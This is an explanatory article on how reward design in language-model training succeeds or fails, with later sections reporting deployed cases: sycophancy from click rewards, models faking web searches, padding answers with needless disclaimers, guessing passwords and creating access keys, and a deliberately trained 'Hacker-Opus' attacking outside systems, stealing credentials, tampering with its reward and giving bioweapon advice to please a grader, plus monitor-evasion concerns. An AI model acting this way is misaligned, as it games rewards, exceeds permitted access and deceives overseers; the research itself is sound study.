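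Policies tended to start exploiting a bias sooner if the feature it rewarded already accompanied good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. In the instruction task, the ratio was 1.09 for the favoured words, which the policy began to exploit at step 116, and 0.53 for self-praise, which it began to exploit at step 478. This may be because rewarding good answers also reinforces the features that accompany them.

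A bias discovered late in training could still do harm. Training on the ordinary rubric score raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A developer who stops testing after a few hundred steps could miss such a failure. However, the bonus was large, so weaker biases in real graders may do less harm or take longer to do it.

### Scoring each step on part of the rubric

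If a criterion such as "well organized" appears in thousands of rubrics, a policy can satisfy it in all of them with the same template. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step to make such shortcuts less reliable. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

The average direction of the updates before standardization stays the same, but the updates vary more. They vary most for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion, since that advantage vanishes whenever the criterion is absent. Answers that are better on many criteria keep most of their lead. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition for why the method might work, not an established explanation.

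They trained models on machine-generated medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then tested them on two other benchmarks with a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experiment therefore covers new prompts and rubrics as well as the shift caused by changes in the policy during training. The table shows the stronger grader's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
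|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak, but it reduced the decline afterwards. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who could stop training at the peak would therefore gain little from dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria led to a slightly lower score on the medical test than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little.

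Randomly dropping criteria gives less protection when several of them cover the same requirement. If three such criteria are each dropped independently 50% of the time, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that dropping overlapping criteria together improved results further on both tests and at every model size.

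They also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the policy's current answers. The final medical score was 27.0, lower than with no intervention. Like averaging reward models, dropout limits how much a policy gains from one faulty part of the reward, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### Errors among the best answers

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should concentrate on distinguishing excellent answers from merely good ones. Suppose the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a proxy's scores are spread the same way but may be assigned to the wrong answers. As before, ideal training with a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/λ). With λ = 0.1, this factor is about 148 times larger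 for an answer scored 1 than for one scored 0.5. A correct proxy raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.90. If the proxy ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order, average quality is still 0.90, but if it reverses the better half, average quality is only 0.60. The KL divergence is 1.3 nats in all three cases, so measuring it would not reveal the difference.

These examples only rearrange answers within the better or worse half. A terrible answer that gets a top score, as gibberish did from a leading reward model, is just as dangerous. The theorem therefore supports checking the answers the proxy scores highest, whether or not they are good.

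To make rubrics better at telling the best answers apart, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, score a pool of answers from strong models, and compare the two best. GPT-4.1 then added criteria that separated those two and repeated the process. In one medical case, two answers tied until it added a criterion requiring the answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

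The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the original and refined rubrics and compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. Refinement raised its win rate from 21.7% to 34.4% on medical questions and from 37.2% to 49.6% on financial ones. It delayed overoptimization but didn't prevent it. The refined rubrics matched the judge's preferences on only 47.9% of pairs of high-quality answers, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as wrong.

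GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so the win rates partly measure how well the rubrics captured its own preferences. But scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, whose criteria came from physicians.

The study also found that adding 5,000 answers from other models to a preference model's training data didn't help it guide the policy, although similar answers improved the rubrics. Zhang and colleagues note that other developers have successfully trained preference models on up to 20 million such answers. Rubrics may therefore have their greatest advantage over preference models in specialist fields where data are scarce.

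### Written feedback as instructions or training data

An expert's written comments can be turned into a rubric or used to train the grader. Ye and Benton (2026) compared these two uses in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, on two tasks with no exact answers. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert and gave written feedback and a score on each text it reviewed. The grader was a copy of the model being trained.

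Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which would be far too expensive with human experts. They then measured how much of the resulting improvement each cheaper method achieved.

| How the grader learned the expert's standards | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's original grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on the expert's feedback | Up to 35% | About 35% |
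| Fine-tuning on the expert's full feedback | About 80% to 100% | 100% |

The rubrics needed about 50 times fewer expert reviews than direct training for stories, and about 30 times fewer for research plans. Fine-tuning needed more reviews than the rubrics, but reached 80% on stories with up to 20 times fewer reviews than direct training. Repeatedly rewriting the rubrics as the policy changed brought little further improvement. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the original instructions, so a more capable grader may benefit less from written guidance.

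Ye and Benton also trained a grader for stories on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as in their largest fine-tuning run. The policy overoptimized this reward within 200 steps in every round, even with fresh scores for each one. In a smaller test, a grader trained on the feedback without the scores worked as well as one trained on both.

These results suggest that explanations contain information about quality that scores lack. But the grader trained on feedback also reasoned in words before giving a score, while the score-only grader output a number directly, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the training data and how much from the reasoning. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and a human expert's feedback might be less consistent than a model's.

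Detail written into a rubric thus took fewer resources than detail learned by fine-tuning, but was less effective. The most successful reward combined the two by using a network that learned its standards from written explanations and kept receiving new ones as the policy changed.

### One general principle or many specific ones

Written guidance can also be much broader than a rubric. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model reads a written principle and chooses which of two answers follows it better. These choices are used to train a preference model, which supplies the reward. The developers write the principles, but the reward depends on how the language model applies them and what the preference model learns from its choices.

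In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked how detailed the principles need to be. They trained one preference model using principles against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, and another using nine versions of a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Both models used the same questions and answers, so only the principles differed.

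The general principle worked almost as well as the specific ones on some of the traits. It did worst on statements in which an AI insisted on its own identity, where the preference model rated the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to what is good for humanity. The general principle worked only with their largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, and not with a 52-billion-parameter model.

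Training on the general principle also carried over to behaviour that the training questions didn't target. A preference model trained on this principle with a wider set of questions was better at recognizing ordinary harmful answers than one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. When the researchers combined the model with helpfulness data and used it as a reward, the resulting chatbot was nearly as harmless as one trained on principles about such harms, and it expressed much less desire for power. Without the helpfulness data, the chatbot became evasive after about 250 steps.

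These tests measured what models said about power and survival, not what they did when they could gain power. Kundu and colleagues also warn that a general principle leaves interpretation to the AI system, and that its interpretation will depend on the culture, language and era of its training data. They conclude that specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

### Training on written specifications

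More recently, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents explaining a specification of the intended values, then fine-tuned them on examples of the desired behaviour. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which two models received identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. Before this, one model had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to a concern for affordability. After fine-tuning, the first model took pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

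The cheese examples fitted both values equally well, so they were as ambiguous as the CoinRun levels. The documents determined which value the model generalized, much as written reasons helped Hwang and colleagues' reward models ignore colour.

Anthropic found that training on a small set of chats about users' ethical dilemmas reduced misaligned behaviour to zero in tests where the model acted on its own with tools. Training on documents about the constitution for its Claude models also improved behaviour, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Both methods change what the policy learns rather than how a reward scores it. The results are evidence that written explanations can reduce goal misgeneralization, but not that a reward based on the same text would withstand optimization.

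*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a more systematic test that trains a model on one value at a time from a constitution and measures how well it then follows many others. These measurements are distinct from the reasons companies give for how they write their specifications.

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate new situations. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions where it considers predictability more important, including one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as more detailed, with granular rules and examples of desired responses. But OpenAI also leaves room for judgement by telling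 models, in the 2025 Model Spec, to consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its wording.

Detailed rules still need interpretation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* cites research in which people and AI models had considerable discretion when labelling answers, even with a detailed specification. Kundu and colleagues' results give some support to Anthropic's reasoning, because a general principle covered harms that the training questions didn't target. They also support writing specific rules for harms that developers can foresee. Li and colleagues' method allows a more direct test, because researchers can change the specification, keep the fine-tuning the same, and compare how the models behave in situations that neither covers.

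## Deployed systems: failures traced to their rewards

Developers train commercial language models on many rewards at once and seldom publish the details. But when a model misbehaves, its developer can search the training records for a cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several investigations in which they traced misbehavior wholly or partly to a reward.

### Thumbs-up ratings and a flattering chatbot

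On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned the clicks into a reward. But reinforcement learning scores newly written answers, which no user has rated, so the reward almost certainly came from a model trained to predict clicks. If so, it was a learned reward model trained on coarse data, and the case can't count as a failure of coarse rewards alone or of learned reward models alone.

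OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the click reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher overall as long as the click reward has less than a third of the total weight. Above that, the flattering answer does, even though neither reward has changed. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

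The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But that trial measured approval partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it was prone to miss the same problems as the reward. None of the pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well.

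Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It then added tests for sycophancy and decided that bad behaviour could block a launch even if user trials went well, but none of these changes removes the click reward.

According to OpenAI, people were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A thumbs-up on a programming answer may mean that the code ran, but on marriage advice it may mean only that the user liked hearing it. The same rating can therefore become a worse proxy for answer quality as the questions change.

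### A reward for playfulness

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to a reward for "Nerdy", an optional personality meant to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge.

The first clue came from usage data. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training answers that used the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

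OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Some of the model's answers also became examples for later training, which could reinforce the habit even where the reward didn't apply. *Wrong the Same Way* described a similar spread between multiplication problems, but there a check on the other problems could counteract it, whereas the Nerdy reward did nothing to discourage creature words in ordinary answers.

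OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to its coding tool, Codex.

The evidence against this reward is stronger than in the sycophancy case because OpenAI compared scores for answers to the same tasks. But the comparison doesn't show that the words themselves raised the scores. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and may have scored highly for that.

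### Shortcuts found during training

GPT-5.1 also used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Jayjader, a forum user, quotes OpenAI as blaming a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. According to the quoted passage, an evaluation based on GPT-5's real traffic revealed the problem, which made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release. OpenAI later included a test for this behaviour in its safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Like the faulty bonus in the bicycle simulation, the bug rewarded a step that usually helps, whether or not it did.

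Anthropic caught another problem before release. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Mythos Preview model learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to its answers. The model also addressed notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught these habits, and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

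A third case comes from training a model to operate a computer through its screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes training tasks that opened on a login screen but supplied no working password. The model earned more reward when it guessed common passwords, such as "admin123", than when it didn't. In more extreme cases, it created new access keys to get past the login.

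Anthropic's staff noticed this while reviewing training records by hand. They then built a test from computer-use tasks that hadn't shown the problem in training. Every Claude model they tested tried to guess or find credentials in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 took more serious steps to get around the restrictions in about 20% of attempts. Since all the models tried to get credentials, the test can't show how much the faulty tasks contributed.

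An audit found that about half of the computer-use tasks either rewarded hacking or left an obvious way to do it. Anthropic temporarily removed these tasks from future training and added others that discourage hacking. It had tested new tasks for loopholes before using them, but the older models it tested with weren't capable enough to find some of the hacks. A reward can therefore pass a careful inspection and fail later because the policy has improved, as happened in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations.

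The table classifies all five rewards by the four properties from the first section. The developers disclosed few technical details, so entries marked "probably" are inferences.

| Reward | Source | Levels | How often | Considerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User clicks | Users, probably through a model that predicts their clicks | Two in the data, probably continuous in training | Once per answer | Whatever pleased or annoyed the user |
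| Nerdy personality | Probably a language model or learned reward model | Undisclosed | Probably once per answer | One: style |
| Web-tool bug | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | One: apparent use of the tool |
| Honesty | Probably a language model or learned reward model | Undisclosed | Probably once per answer | One: honesty |
| Login-screen tasks | Probably a program check | Probably two | Probably once per task | One: finishing the task |

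Most of these rewards covered a single consideration, and in each case the policy learned behaviour that scored well without serving the reward's purpose. The number of reward levels is unknown in most cases, so these failures offer little evidence about whether finer scoring would have helped.

### From cheating on tasks to attacking computers

Rewarding a model for cheating on some tasks may also make it behave worse on others. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments, each with a task, the tools for doing it and a reward. In all 80, either a model had already cheated during real training or reviewers had found a way to cheat.

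The researchers called the resulting model Hacker-Opus and put it in simulations of recent security incidents, with another language model inventing the results of Hacker-Opus's commands. In one simulation, Hacker-Opus was told that it had real internet access but was not allowed to target anything outside the exercise. It attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. In another, it stole credentials, tried to fetch the answer key through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, and tried to take over the program that graded it.

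A third simulation included notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus read the notes, confirmed that the site appeared real and attacked it to get the answer key. In other tests, Hacker-Opus tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons.

The copy this training started from never carried out an unauthorized attack. Comparing it with the trained model can't, on its own, separate the effect of cheating from that of long training on difficult tasks. Anthropic's released models are a rough control, since they also went through extensive reinforcement learning but with fewer loopholes. None of those tested misbehaved to the same degree.

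Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader and where misbehaviour would not have earned a reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. This makes sense if it had learned to pursue a high score. Unlike the CoinRun levels, an environment where cheating works favours the wrong goal, because pursuing the score earns more reward than doing the task as intended.

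Anthropic reports that adding training environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce this kind of reward seeking. It also tries to remove the loopholes. In April 2026 it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Some bad environments still got through, in part because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

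Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to real incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The evidence for this is weaker than that from the simulations. Anthropic later investigated why one model tended to explain away signs that its targets were real. It found no single root cause, and the tendency didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training environments didn't directly reward it.

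### Rates across model generations

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish measurements of cheating and related behaviour in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 with models going back to Claude Opus 4.6.

| Measurement | Earlier models | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: cheating that earned reward in coding environments | 0.12% to 0.44% | 0.06% |
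| Anthropic: final report contradicts the work done, in shared environments | 0.59% (Opus 4.6), then 0.16% to 0.30% in recent models | 0.18% |
| OpenAI: substantial attack on a forbidden system holding an answer, on the hardest security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tries to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: serious misconduct in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

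Most of these rates fell from one generation to the next. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, similarly compares cheating rates on coding problems that have no honest solution. The rates were 45.0% for Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Mythos Preview, and they fell to 37.5% and 20.0% respectively when the prompt discouraged cheating.

The models try to cheat more often than the low rates of rewarded cheating suggest. In environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent earlier models, Anthropic flagged attempts to obtain answers or hidden tests in about 20% to 28% of training episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Rewarded cheating can also become less common because developers have closed loopholes. Anthropic warns that each model trained on a different mix of environments.

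OpenAI's figure for serious misconduct is based on 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks. Its monitor identified misconduct by reading each model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Some of the decline may therefore be due to the monitor catching less of Astra's misconduct. Astra also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8% for Sol. But Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded the cases where either model mentioned this.

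A clean result on one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour on a similar one. Astra never attacked the forbidden system in OpenAI's test. But when the UK government's AI Security Institute gave it simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra sometimes noticed that the environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

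Comparisons between companies are harder because each uses its own tests. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) ran one set of tests on models from several companies and found the most gaming in xAI's Grok 4 and the least in Claude models. Nishimura-Gasparian also found that training models to reason increases gaming, so the declines reported in the system cards probably depend on continued work to reduce it.

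### Why these cases can't rank the two kinds of reward

Developers choose which failures to publish, and some are much harder to keep private than others. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so users were almost certain to notice a change in its personality. Nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the three discarded days of training if the company hadn't reported them. Counting published failures of coarse and rich rewards therefore doesn't reveal which kind fails more often.

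The rewards also act together, so one could blame the sycophancy on the click reward, which favoured agreeable answers, or on OpenAI giving too little weight to the reward that had discouraged them. OpenAI's early assessment was that newer data and changes to the model's memory may also have contributed, although each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

None of these investigations compares otherwise identical models trained on the two kinds of reward. The goblin investigation came closest to isolating a single reward, but it compared the scores of individual answers rather than models trained with and without it. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could train one copy on predicted clicks, another on detailed ratings of the same answers, and a third on neither, then count how often each flatters people who ask for personal advice.
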